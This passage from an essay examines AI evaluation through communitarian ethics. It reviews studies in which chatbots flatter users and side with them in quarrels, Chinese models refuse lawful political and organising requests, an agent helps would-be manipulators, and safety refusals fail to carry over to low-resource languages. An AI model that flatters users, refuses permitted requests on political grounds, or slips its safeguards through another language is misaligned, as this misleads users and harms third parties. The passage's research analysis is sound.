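Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes Chinese measures, in force since 15 July 2026, that come close to covering this case. Under Article 8, providers may not cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependency and damage users' real relationships. Honest answers to a boy like Daniel would be lawful if the rule covers only damage done through flattery or dependency, but his parents would have a complaint if a weaker family tie were enough by itself.

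Another provision, more dangerous for Daniel, requires providers to let parents receive safety alerts and view summaries of a child's use. His parents could learn from a summary exactly what he is hiding. The measures cover only services that offer continuing emotional interaction, not question-answering or study tools, so whether they applied to him would depend on which product he used.

Kwame Gyekye's moderate communitarianism leaves people free to question communal practices, and it would give Daniel rights that his family and church must respect. But Gyekye let a community override individual rights in some circumstances, and Bernard Matolino has argued that this leaves him close to the radical view he opposed. In February 2024 the parliament of Ghana, Gyekye's own country, passed a Human Sexual Rights and Family Values Bill that set prison terms for people who identify as gay. A follower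 of Gyekye who wanted to condemn the bill would need a further argument that family values cannot override this liberty.

Confucian texts don't settle the question either. Shun married without telling his parents, which suggests that a son may keep something from his parents to preserve his bond with them. Elsewhere, however, Mencius explains that Shun did so because having no descendants is the worst failure of filial piety, and that reason offers little support to a gay son.

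Kymlicka supports "external protections" for minorities against the wider society but is wary of "internal restrictions" on their own members. Palma uses the same terms to criticise his theory in *The Subject of Minority Rights*. If Daniel's church asked the developer to stop mentioning youth groups, that would be an internal restriction, and Kymlicka's view gives the developer a reason to refuse. It gives less reason to refuse Daniel's parents, since liberals also allow parents some control over a 16-year-old.

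The feminist philosopher Marilyn Friedman offers the most useful reply. In "Feminism and Modern Friendship" (1989), she objects that communitarians model community on families, neighbourhoods and nations, which people do not choose, and neglect chosen communities such as friendships, where people who did not fit in at home often find support. On Friedman's view, an evaluator should count Daniel's new friends in the youth group as well as his lost evenings with his parents. If he never went to the group and now talks only to the chatbot, the result looks much worse, for reasons that don't depend on his parents' authority.

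### Criticism as a harm to social harmony

A government can make the parents' complaint on behalf of a whole nation. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and forbid content "undermining national unity and social stability". *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets a test for such content and has been in force since 1 November 2025. Developers write at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks and update them every month. At least 90% of the sampled output must contain none of the risks. The list of risks includes undermining national unity and social stability alongside ethnic discrimination, defamation and invasion of privacy.

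China already has a safety evaluation that scores damage to something like a shared good. On paper, it also limits censorship by requiring developers to test their models on at least 500 questions that the models should not refuse, including questions about China's political system, beliefs and ethnic groups.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as damage. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined sample test questions sold as a supplement to the standard. A key body in drafting the standard helped write the questions, which class efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as "undermining national unity". The researcher Alex Colville then asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and instead praised the Chinese government's work. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some but also praised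 official projects.

One question put to three models cannot establish how common such answers are, but it does illustrate a problem with scoring harm to communities when smaller communities exist within larger ones. The Uyghurs' culture is a shared good by any of the definitions philosophers have offered, and here a rule meant to protect the larger community gives developers a reason to withhold help from people who want to preserve that culture.

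The evidence on political refusals in general is better. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, a hundred times each. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the five others between 0% and 2.8%. Some answers were worse than refusals. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. The gap narrowed on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology cannot explain all of the gap. Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals, though the Chinese model that refused least was a version released before the 2023 measures took effect.

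In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied which political requests AI models refuse. They wrote requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity and set each one in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. Some asked for help stating an opinion and others for help organising people, and each either supported or opposed the government. The Chinese models refused the same request more often when it was set in China. Organising also affected refusals more than criticism of the government did. The models refused more often to help organise people than to help state an opinion, even when the cause was pro-government.

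The broader comparison of Chinese and American models was inconclusive. The gap in their refusal rates was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones, but if the country labels were shuffled at random among the models, a difference that large would appear about a quarter of the time. The experiment with matched requests is more convincing because it compares each model with itself.

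Concern for harmony does not explain this pattern well, because a petition supporting the government brings people together without offending officials. If the models discourage citizens from acting together at all, an evaluator who took collective harm seriously would have to count that against them, since they are discouraging something people can do only as a group.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) read China's draft rules on AI companions as moving well beyond content control to address wider social risks such as addiction and psychological harm, so it would be wrong to dismiss every Chinese rule about relationships as a pretext. Article 8 of the final rules combines the two concerns, prohibiting damage to relationships in the same list as inciting subversion and violating socialist core values. Someone can support the prohibition on damaging relationships and oppose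 the others, but a company operating in China has to obey them all.

Confucian texts offer the best reply to a government that suppresses criticism for the sake of harmony, because such a government cannot dismiss them as foreign. Yan Ying's soup analogy is one example. In the *Analects*, Confucius says that a gentleman harmonises without conforming, while a petty person conforms without harmonising. In the *Zuo Commentary*, the minister Zichan refuses to close the village schools where people meet to criticise the government. He says he can learn from their complaints, and compares silencing them to damming a river, because the flood is worse when the dam bursts.

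As a reading of the tradition, this settles the case in favour of the critic, but it does less for the organiser. Remonstrance usually means one person speaking frankly to a superior, who is free to ignore the advice. The models in the experiment by Liu and colleagues were least likely to help people organise, and organisers need a right of association, which Gyekye's limits on the community could supply. Kymlicka would add external protections for minorities such as the Uyghurs, and cites the Chinese and Indonesian governments as examples of elites who denounce human rights to avoid challenges from within. Feminist critics would ask who has to stay silent for a society to count as harmonious. None of these replies gives Chinese citizens a way to make their government listen.

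### A council that signs for everyone

Authority to control, the second CARE principle, gives a people's own institutions a say over its data. Suppose the council of a people of 2,000 votes five to four to license its archive of recorded stories to an AI company and spend the money on a clinic. About 900 members, many of them sons and daughters of the people recorded, sign a petition against the deal. The company has permission from the recognised authority, so someone who checked only who had agreed would find nothing wrong.

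In 1998 Iceland's parliament passed a law allowing a company, deCODE Genetics, to build a database from the whole population's medical records, excluding only people who opted out. About 20,000 did. The database was never built, but in 2003 the Supreme Court sided with a woman who wanted to keep her dead father's records out of it, partly because they could reveal facts about her own inherited traits.

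An opt-out suited Iceland fairly well because each record described one patient, though the daughter still had to go to court to protect what her father's file revealed about her. It would suit the archive less well, because a woman could withdraw her grandmother's tapes and keep those stories out of the model, but the company could still use everyone else's recordings to build a machine that speaks her language. She objects to the decision as a whole, so she needs a way to challenge it before training starts.

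Kymlicka's distinction fits this case awkwardly. Keeping a company out would be an external protection, and forbidding members to record their own relatives for another project would be an internal restriction, but here the council is letting an outsider in over members' objections. The main reason for giving the council authority was to protect the people from outsiders, which does little to justify this decision. Gyekye would defend the objectors' right to speak and organise, but he does not say whether 900 of them should prevail over an elected majority. Confucian remonstrance has the same limit, since the council can listen politely to the objectors and still sign.

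An outside court is not necessarily the right body to decide. Kymlicka explains that many American Indian tribes oppose US Supreme Court review of their internal decisions because the Court had approved the conquests that took their land, had denied their rights on racist assumptions, and had never included an Indian justice. Many tribal leaders affirm human rights and would accept an international body as a monitor of the US government's treaty obligations, so they object mainly to who would enforce the rights. Kymlicka considers this distrust reasonable but insists that minority governments, like any others, need institutional checks on their leaders.

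Members can be seriously harmed when no outside body can check a community's decisions. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), Julia Martinez challenged a tribal rule that denied membership to the children of women who married outsiders, but not to the children of men who did. The US Supreme Court held that federal courts could not hear such a suit and left the matter to the tribe. The ruling protected self-government but left Martinez's children excluded. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin later argued that group rights often give more power to the men who already control a group, especially power over family life.

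African feminists have raised the same concern about Ubuntu. According to the University of Cape Town, Mensah and van Wynsberghe (2025) argue that patriarchal readings of Ubuntu can reproduce the exclusion of women. They point to mines and electronic waste sites in the AI supply chain, which often displace or harm women who farm and care for others in rural areas. A village's leaders might welcome the revenue from a mine and report that the community had benefited. Under this feminist version of Ubuntu, an evaluator would also ask the women and expect whoever harmed them to repair the damage.

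Mensah and van Wynsberghe offer little detail about procedure, however. Amugongo and colleagues provide some: they want any framework for trust in AI to include a record of whom the developers consulted and how they encoded the participants' values. The archive's record should also include how many people objected and why, without naming them, since a small community can punish its dissenters. A vote of all the members would be better still, because it would stop the council from overriding the majority. A minority could still be outvoted, so members would probably also need a right to withhold their own family's recordings whatever the result.

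### Whether people hold the values attributed to them

Like elites, philosophers and AI researchers speak for communities when they write, for example, that Africans put the community before the individual. In *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI*, Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange (2025) asked some Africans directly. Between July and October 2023, they circulated an online questionnaire at workshops on trust and AI in Namibia and Ghana, and among contacts in African companies and institutions. They received 166 responses and removed nine from people who had not grown up in Africa, leaving 157 respondents from 25 countries.

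Two of the 36 questions asked how strongly people agreed with statements about community and individual freedom. Respondents overwhelmingly agreed that nobody makes it alone in life and that "we must always consider our families, neighbours and colleagues". They were divided over the contrasting statement that every person has the right to do whatever they want without considering how others might judge them.

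| Country where respondents grew up | Majority view of the individualist statement |
|---|---|
| Namibia | 55% agreed |
| South Africa | 53% agreed |
| Nigeria | 52% disagreed |
| Ethiopia | 60% disagreed |
| Zambia | 83% disagreed |

These percentages are less precise than they look. Amugongo and colleagues compared ten countries, some with only a handful of respondents, so 83% could mean five Zambians out of six. The difference between countries was statistically significant, but it was one of many comparisons. About nine in ten respondents had a university degree, 46 lived outside Africa, and all answered the questionnaire in English. They can hardly represent a farmer in rural Zambia, as the researchers acknowledge.

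The survey's wording is also a problem. It is easy to agree that nobody succeeds alone, but most liberals would not defend a right to do "whatever they want". A person can also accept both statements, believing that people should consider their families but have the right to ignore them. Amugongo and colleagues say their respondents often emphasised communal relations over individual freedoms, but the divided answers support this only weakly. The survey also had no comparison group from elsewhere, so it cannot show that Africans are more communal than other people.

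When the survey's respondents were asked in an open question what trust meant to them, many wrote about honesty, goodwill and reciprocity. One described feeling safe enough to "have an opinion that differs with those I'm in the company of". For this respondent, the freedom to dissent is part of a good relationship, so an evaluator who took rare disagreement as a sign of trust could give a high score to a group whose members don't feel safe dissenting. Amugongo and colleagues also warn that communal values can discourage people from voicing concerns, so people may have objections even if they raise none during a consultation.

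A more general criticism is that the contrast between Western individualism and non-Western community is a caricature. The Nigerian philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò argues in *Against Decolonisation* (2022) that Africans have long made ideas such as individual liberty and the rule of law their own. He thinks that treating these ideas as belonging to the West denies Africans' agency in choosing and reshaping them. On this view, writers who reject individual rights on Africans' behalf deny that agency as colonizers did, even though they claim to oppose colonialism.

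Kymlicka argues that Western majorities also act to protect their own society and culture, which is largely why they limit immigration and require newcomers to learn the national language. He imagines the United Nations voting to merge all the countries of the Americas into a single Spanish-speaking state. English-speaking Canadians and Americans would refuse, for the same reasons that Indigenous peoples and the Québécois give for governing themselves. He suggests that people call these reasons collectivist mainly when a minority gives them.

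The caricature still appears in current writing on AI. Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御* (roughly, "Embedded Values and Procedural Defence"), compares American and Chinese rules on artificial intimacy. According to Xin, the American approach relies on individual rational choice, with the law stepping in only for extremes such as suicide, while the Chinese approach places the risks within a network of social relations. This is partly true, since the Chinese measures do mention damage to real relationships. But California's 2025 law on companion chatbots also requires them to remind children every three hours to take a break. The Chinese measures let each user copy and delete their own chat history, and normally require separate consent before a provider trains a model on sensitive personal data.

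The objection is strongest against arguments that attribute values to a community, such as the argument that a model for Zambia should favour the family because Zambians do. Anyone who argues this way needs evidence about what Zambians value, and should expect them to disagree with one another. The objection has little force against arguments about shared goods. If a town loses its mediators or a people loses its bargaining power over its language, the loss is as real in Canada as in Zambia, and nobody has to prove that those affected are communitarians.

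## Experiments on what AI does to human relationships

Experiments can test whether AI causes losses like these. The clearest results so far concern people who ask a chatbot for advice after falling out with someone.

### Advice after a quarrel

Sycophantic AI flatters its users or agrees with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues began by measuring how common this is in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). They gave 11 language models 11,587 prompts and counted how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. Two thousand of the prompts were posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. Developers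 have since replaced many of these models, including GPT-4o, so current rates may differ.

Three experiments tested how such replies affect people. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were wrong. In the third, participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a supportive or critical chatbot for eight rounds. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows the difference in ratings between people who received sycophantic replies and those who received critical ones.

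| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 points (about 62%) | −1.34 points (about 28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 points (about 43%) | −1.04 points (about 21%) |
| Participant's own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.03 points (about 25%) | −0.49 points (about 10%) |

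Neither the tone of the reply nor the label changed these effects significantly. Participants also wrote letters to the other person, in which about 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Yet people trusted the sycophantic replies more, and said they were about 13% more likely to go back for similar advice.

The main weakness is that the flattering replies were compared with critical ones, which disapproved of what the user had done. The gap could therefore arise because flattery made people less willing to apologise, because criticism made them more willing, or both. Cheng and colleagues had considered neutral replies, but found that readers often took them as approval. They also measured people's intentions shortly after they read a reply, not whether anyone reconciled. In the preprint of the same paper,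 Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they chose fairly minor, ambiguous conflicts for the live chat to avoid distressing anyone, so the results reveal little about affairs, violence or family feuds.

### The person who never used the chatbot

Suppose Ana shouts at her flatmate Ben and then asks a chatbot whether she overreacted. The chatbot replies that she was right to defend herself, so she drops the idea of apologising. Ben, who neither used the chatbot nor saw the conversation, has lost an apology and perhaps a friend because of it. Ana feels better and rates the reply highly, so a developer who surveyed users would record a success.

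The experiments support part of this story by showing that the type of reply affects how willing people are to repair a relationship. Less willing people plausibly apologise less often, but nobody followed the participants to check. Whether Ben is worse off also depends on the quarrel. The forum had judged the user to be in the wrong in the imagined conflicts, so the other person probably deserved an apology, but nobody heard the other side of the real ones. If Ben had been bullying Ana for months, her refusal to apologise might be good for her and give him no fair grounds for complaint.

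This is good evidence of a risk to third parties, though it does not measure the harm they suffer. The risk is relational, so a tester would have to study both people to find the harm, as with the two sisters.

### Three weeks of flattery

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week trial to test whether repeated flattery changes how people feel about their friends, which a single conversation can't show. They recruited 1,364 US adults to match the census by age, gender and ethnicity, and randomly assigned them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The neutral chatbot gave several perspectives without taking a side, a comparison the earlier experiments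 lacked.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among people who used the neutral one. The difference is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person with the sycophantic chatbot would be the less satisfied one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if flattery made no difference. The groups didn't differ significantly in how much time they spent with other people or how well they felt others understood them.

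There was a larger change in how users compared the chatbot with friends and family. Users of the neutral chatbot felt that people understood them better than it did, by 0.56 points. Among users of the sycophantic chatbot, this gap was only 0.13 points. Ibrahim and colleagues think the narrower gap explains the fall in satisfaction, because friendships take effort and seem worse when compared with a chatbot that requires none. Their statistical analysis is consistent with this, but they randomised the type of chatbot and not the gap, so something else could have caused both the narrower gap and the fall in satisfaction.

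The trial showed no effect on the hours participants spent with friends, but a small loss in how satisfying they found that time. Nobody asked the friends, who might not have noticed any change. The loss could be an early stage of the withdrawal that worries Confucian and Ubuntu writers, or it could fade as the novelty wears off. It may also be smaller in everyday use, because Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics where the user was doing something unwise and flattery could do damage.

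In a shorter experiment with 592 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot led participants to expect that a friend, relative or partner would take more effort to understand them. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. Both effects were small, but they suggest how talking to a chatbot might lead someone not to talk to a friend.

In a further experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral chatbot did. Part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from the criticism in their comparison group. The two results are still compatible, because someone can be unwilling to apologise without blaming the other person more.

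Letting users choose a chatbot's style probably won't solve the problem. When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. More of them said it understood them best than said it gave the most useful advice.

### Companion chatbots and loneliness

People also use chatbots for company, and the evidence on this is mixed. In experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, published in 2026 as "AI companions reduce loneliness", people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion. It helped about as much as talking to another person and more than watching videos. This is a real benefit, especially for someone with nobody to call. But people who feel less lonely after a chat may later have either more or less contact with other people.

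In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) looked for longer-term effects by randomly assigning 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games. Participants filled in a standard loneliness questionnaire and rated their social health, including whether they felt they belonged in their community. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships.

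That result makes large effects from light use unlikely, but it can't rule out small ones. A simple comparison of two groups of about 90 people would detect an effect the size of the flattery trial's effect on satisfaction only about a quarter of the time. Ten minutes a day is also far less than the heaviest users spend.

Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who wanted company more tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and that those who saw it that way reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. Participants rated this impact from harmful to helpful, but the main analysis used only the distance from the neutral midpoint, so someone who thought Replika had greatly improved their marriage would get the same score as someone who thought it had ruined theirs.

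The largest of these trials, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), followed 981 people over four weeks and more than 300,000 messages. It measured loneliness separately from how much people socialised with family and friends, which matters because someone can see people every day and still feel lonely. The researchers randomly assigned whether participants typed or spoke to the chatbot and what they talked about. People who used it more each day ended up lonelier and socialised less. But participants largely chose how much to use it, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

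These trials don't show that companion chatbots generally drive people apart within a month. They also can't rule out harm to relationships, because none followed people long enough to detect a friendship lapsing or a family drifting apart.

### Who counts as harmed

Researchers have begun to classify the ways AI can harm relationships. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, separate how people rely on a companion chatbot from the effects of that reliance. They list 14 behaviours that may be signs of overreliance, such as letting the chatbot decide whether one's feelings are justified. They also list 35 kinds of harm at three levels: the individual (such as loneliness), the pair (such as less satisfaction with a relationship), and a person's wider social ties (such as isolation).

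They applied the scheme to 114 transcripts donated by 110 adult users of Replika and a similar service, Character.AI. At least one possible sign of overreliance appeared in 63% of the transcripts. Harm appeared in only about 10%, and someone could rely heavily on a chatbot without any visible harm. Separating overreliance from harm keeps testers from treating affection for a chatbot as harmful in itself.

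The scheme is less suited to finding harm between people. Of the 117 instances of harm, 83 were to the individual, 33 to a pair and one, a divorce, to wider social ties. But a pair can be a user and a chatbot. By the scheme's definitions, 27 of the 33 concerned the user's tie to the chatbot, mostly dependency on it, so at most six concerned a tie to another person. Even the isolation category covers only the user's isolation. If a user stopped seeing a friend, the scheme would have no category for the friend's loss, and the transcript would not include the friend's account.

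In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) fill this gap by classifying harms that arise because people have emotions. They sort these harms by whether they fall on individuals, groups, third parties or society. Ben would be a third party. They argue that when chatbots become people's main confidants, some of the harm falls on partners, friends and relatives who cannot contest the chatbot's influence or even identify it.

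The paper is conceptual, with no new data, and some of its claims go beyond the evidence. It states that third parties suffer real harm, but the experiments it cites by Cheng and colleagues measured only what users intended. It also states that harms at the higher levels differ in kind from harms to individuals and are not sums of them. Third-party harm is a poor example of this, because a third party such as Ben is an individual, and a tester could add his loss to Ana's. The groups Ifländer and colleagues describe are usually sets of people who share a characteristic, such as Black people whose emotions software misreads as anger, which is an injustice that matters but not a collective harm.

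### Detecting the risk in conversations

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether software could detect the 14 signs of overreliance. They gave three open-weight language models a message, with up to five messages on either side for context, and asked whether the message showed a particular sign. They scored the answers with F1, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if a detector finds most real cases and is right about most of the cases it flags. For 12 of the 14 signs, at least one version of the detector met their standard, which included an F1 of at least 0.70.

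The detectors missed every instance of the other two behaviours, which were returning compulsively to the chatbot and saying that one no longer needs to talk to other people. The second is most directly connected with relational harm. It appeared only five times, so the detectors may have missed it partly because there were so few examples.

The good scores also come from an artificial mix, with one real case for every four messages that did not show the behaviour. In the transcripts, users claimed that the chatbot understood or supported them as no human could in only 16 of 12,726 messages. If a detector caught 90% of such claims and raised a false alarm on 2% of other messages, about 92% of its alarms would be correct in the test mix. In the full set of messages, it would find about 14 real claims and raise about 254 false alarms, so only about 5% of its alarms would be correct. Nguyen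 and colleagues warn against reading their scores as estimates of accuracy in real use, and say that automated detection alone should not justify drastic intervention.

The detectors were tested on signs of overreliance, not on the harms themselves, so nobody yet knows how well such software would detect relational harm. Human readers agreed fairly well on the harms they saw, but 13 of the 35 kinds of harm never appeared. A company would also have to monitor very intimate conversations to use the method.

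### When the user wants to manipulate someone

In the cases so far, the user means no harm. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) studies users who want an AI agent's help to deceive or control another person. Half of the 110 prompts in its benchmark come from would-be manipulators, who ask, for example, how to keep someone emotionally hooked or make a false story more believable. The other half come from possible victims, who ask how to set limits or whether a new online friend's behaviour is suspicious. A safe agent should refuse the manipulators and help the victims, so an agent that refused every question about manipulation would do badly.

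Tan and colleagues tested an agent running Llama 3.2, a small open model, with another AI model as judge. The agent gave harmful help in 69% of the manipulators' cases and 2% of the victims'. A general instruction to be safe reduced the manipulators' figure only to 60%. They then added a filter that blocked risky replies to manipulators, and the judge found no harmful help.

That zero is weaker evidence than it seems because the filter used the same judge's scores to decide what to block, though a second judge model also found no harmful replies after filtering. In the main test, the filter was given information about which prompts came from manipulators, which it would not have in real use. Without this information, it still stopped the harmful replies, but it also blocked an answer to someone who asked whether a chat partner was being manipulative.

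People also found it hard to judge which replies gave harmful help. When three annotators labelled 60 replies, their reliability score (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) was 0.90 for refusals but only 0.49 for harmful help. Advice on winning back someone who is pulling away, for example, can be ordinary or controlling, depending on facts the prompt leaves out.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their labels reflect their own cultural and academic backgrounds. They warn that secrecy, rapid intimacy and pressure to be exclusive may be normal or even protective in other cultures, so the filter could wrongly refuse to help some populations. This can also happen within one society. Daniel, the gay teenager who has not come out to anyone, needs secrecy to stay safe, and a filter that treated hiding a relationship as a warning sign might refuse to help him.

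The benchmark comes closer than most to measuring relational harm because its scoring accounts for what a reply could do to someone outside the conversation. But it still measures only text, so it shows that an agent will help write a manipulative message without showing how often such messages work or how they affect recipients.

### Whose relationships the studies measure

Most of this evidence comes from the United States. Cheng et al. and Ibrahim et al. recruited only people based there, and both warn that the results may not hold in other cultures. Guingrich and Graziano report that 1% of their participants, about two people, were American Indian or Alaska Native. Nguyen et al. studied English-speaking adults. None of these studies set out to sample a southern African, Chinese or Indigenous community, so they do not directly test what Ubuntu, Confucian or Indigenous writers say about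 their own societies.

This could change the direction of an effect as well as its size. Shelley Taylor and colleagues found in 2004 that Asian Americans and Koreans sought support from others less often than white Americans did when stressed, partly because they worried about disturbing their relationships. For people with this worry, a chatbot would replace fewer conversations with friends and might even reduce strain on their relationships. It might also become the only place where they talked about their problems. We can't tell from American data which is more likely.

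The standard for a good relationship also varies. In 2025, Reinecke, Earp and colleagues proposed that researchers measure which norms people apply to AI in roles such as friend, teacher or assistant. They build on earlier work in which a representative sample of Americans said that siblings should care for each other a great deal but not have much authority over each other. In traditional Confucian ethics, the younger sibling should defer to the older. If a chatbot encouraged a woman to overrule her older brother, an evaluator using the American standard might think it had improved the relationship, while a traditional Confucian might think it had damaged it.

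The studies also leave out many of the relationships that these writers care about most. When Nguyen and colleagues searched for research on relational harm, they excluded studies of parents and children because companion chatbots do not usually play those roles. That is reasonable for classifying what happens between a user and a chatbot, but a chatbot can interfere with the relationship between a parent and a child without playing either role. None of the trials followed a pair like Mr Chen and his daughter as a machine took over the care.

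None of them measured a whole family or community either. They collected data from users, and the randomised trials assigned individuals whose friends and neighbours carried on as before. Even with many more participants, such a trial would miss a loss like that of the town's mediation, which becomes large only when many neighbours switch to the chatbot.

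## Safety tests built from African and Indigenous knowledge

Researchers have begun to build safety tests with people whom most AI studies leave out, including professionals in six African countries and schoolteachers in Hawai'i. Some of these tests widen coverage by looking for familiar harms, such as fraud or hate speech, in languages or places that few people had checked. A test changes what researchers measure only if its score depends on something that earlier tests ignored. A test that scores only a chatbot's replies, in any language, would still miss a loss like the town's loss of mediation.

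### The case for more languages, and its limit

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, reports that safety training in English does not transfer reliably to other languages. A model that refuses a harmful request in English may comply with the same request in a language with little training text. This endangers everyone, because English speakers can exploit the gap with a translation app.

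*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages with more than 1.2 billion speakers. It found only 12.8% agreement between languages on whether the response to the same prompt was safe. If that figure requires all 12 languages to agree, the languages differ less than it suggests, because each could match the usual verdict about 84% of the time and still produce it. Some models also refused harmless prompts in less common scripts.

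A test can cover more countries and still be just as narrow. In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) examined SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 factual questions. Colombia appears in 128 of them, but 117 of those, all written by one contributor, ask when a municipality was founded. A count by country would make Colombia look well covered. Zahra and colleagues argue that adding countries would not change the rule that every question must have one indisputable answer, which suits a founding date better than an oral history with several versions. They go too far in claiming that every question requires English-language archives, because they gave every item the middle score on that point, which means that alternatives exist. SimpleQA does not test safety, but developers of safety benchmarks could make the same mistake if they translate their items and keep their old idea of harm.

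### How UbuntuGuard turns a question into a test

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for guardian models, which check what another model receives or writes. The benchmark starts with questions from Google's Amplify Initiative. The paper reports that 155 experts in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda wrote 8,091 questions designed to provoke bad answers. The experts included physicians, teachers, religious leaders and lawyers. Google's paper, *Amplify Initiative* (2025), gives 259 trained experts and leaves out South Africa, and neither paper explains the difference.

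Abdullahi and colleagues took some of the English questions and turned them into test items in four steps:

1. GPT-5 read each question with its context, such as the country and topic, and wrote five to eight rules for how a chatbot should respond.
2. Two other models, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen3-235B, wrote short dialogues. In one version the chatbot obeys every rule, and in the other it breaks at least one.
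3. Google Translate put the rules and dialogues into African languages.
4. A program scored the translations, and the researchers kept an item only if both its rules and its dialogue scored above 70%.

The last step cut the benchmark from 3,572 items in 11 languages to 2,307 in ten. It removed all 261 Tumbuka items and reduced Igbo from 388 items to 98 and Nyanja from 144 to 39. The benchmark therefore has the fewest items in the languages that machines translate worst, which are probably among those where people most need to know how well guardian models work.

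In one item, a user has heard that Nigerian pastors live lavishly and asks whether to become one. GPT-5's rules forbid the chatbot to present the job as a path to quick wealth and require it to recommend practical steps such as shadowing a local pastor and doing community service. In the version that breaks the rules, the chatbot tells the user that starting her own ministry could be lucrative. A guardian model reads the rules and the dialogue and must decide whether the chatbot complied.

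The rules are unusually specific to Nigeria, but the experts supplied only the questions. GPT-5 wrote the rules for what counts as a good answer, with instructions to make them relevant to African contexts. Automatic checks then covered form, such as the number of rules, and four volunteers each reviewed 20 translated items. Abdullahi and colleagues want flexible rules to give regions "a measure of sovereignty" over what counts as acceptable, but they do not report that any of the experts approved these rules.

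### What the scores mean

UbuntuGuard uses the F1 score, as the tests of software for detecting overreliance did. It combines precision, the share of flagged dialogues that really break a rule, with recall, the share of rule-breaking dialogues that the model flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 dialogues break the rules and 100 obey them. A guardian model that flags 80 of the first group and 20 of the second has a precision and recall of 0.8, so its F1 is also 0.8, or 80 on a 100-point scale. A model that flagged all 200 would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 67, so a model that scores in the sixties may be unable to tell the two groups apart.

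| F1 out of 100 | All in English | African-language dialogue, English rules | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| NeMoGuard | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

When everything was in the local language, DeepSeek-3.1, a general-purpose model, did best, though it still lost about 18 points. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, a specialised guardian, lost 43. If about half the dialogues break the rules, as the design implies, it would have scored higher by flagging every dialogue.

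Most of that loss appeared only when the rules were in an African language too. Abdullahi and colleagues suspect that intensive safety training in English made the 120B model less flexible. But OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss-120b, which lacks that training, also did worse than the 20B version (64.6 against 75.4), so the training cannot be the whole explanation. Faulty translation may also contribute, since the translated rules scored far lower than the dialogues before filtering in several languages, including Igbo and Yoruba.

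NeMoGuard scored near zero partly because it relies on fixed categories of danger and cannot adapt to new rules, so it is unlikely to flag a chatbot that calls a ministry lucrative. It did badly even in English, so its scores reflect a different idea of harm as well as poor knowledge of African languages.

The 15 models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. But the gap between English and African languages is large enough that a developer should not assume a good English score will carry over.

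### One dialogue at a time

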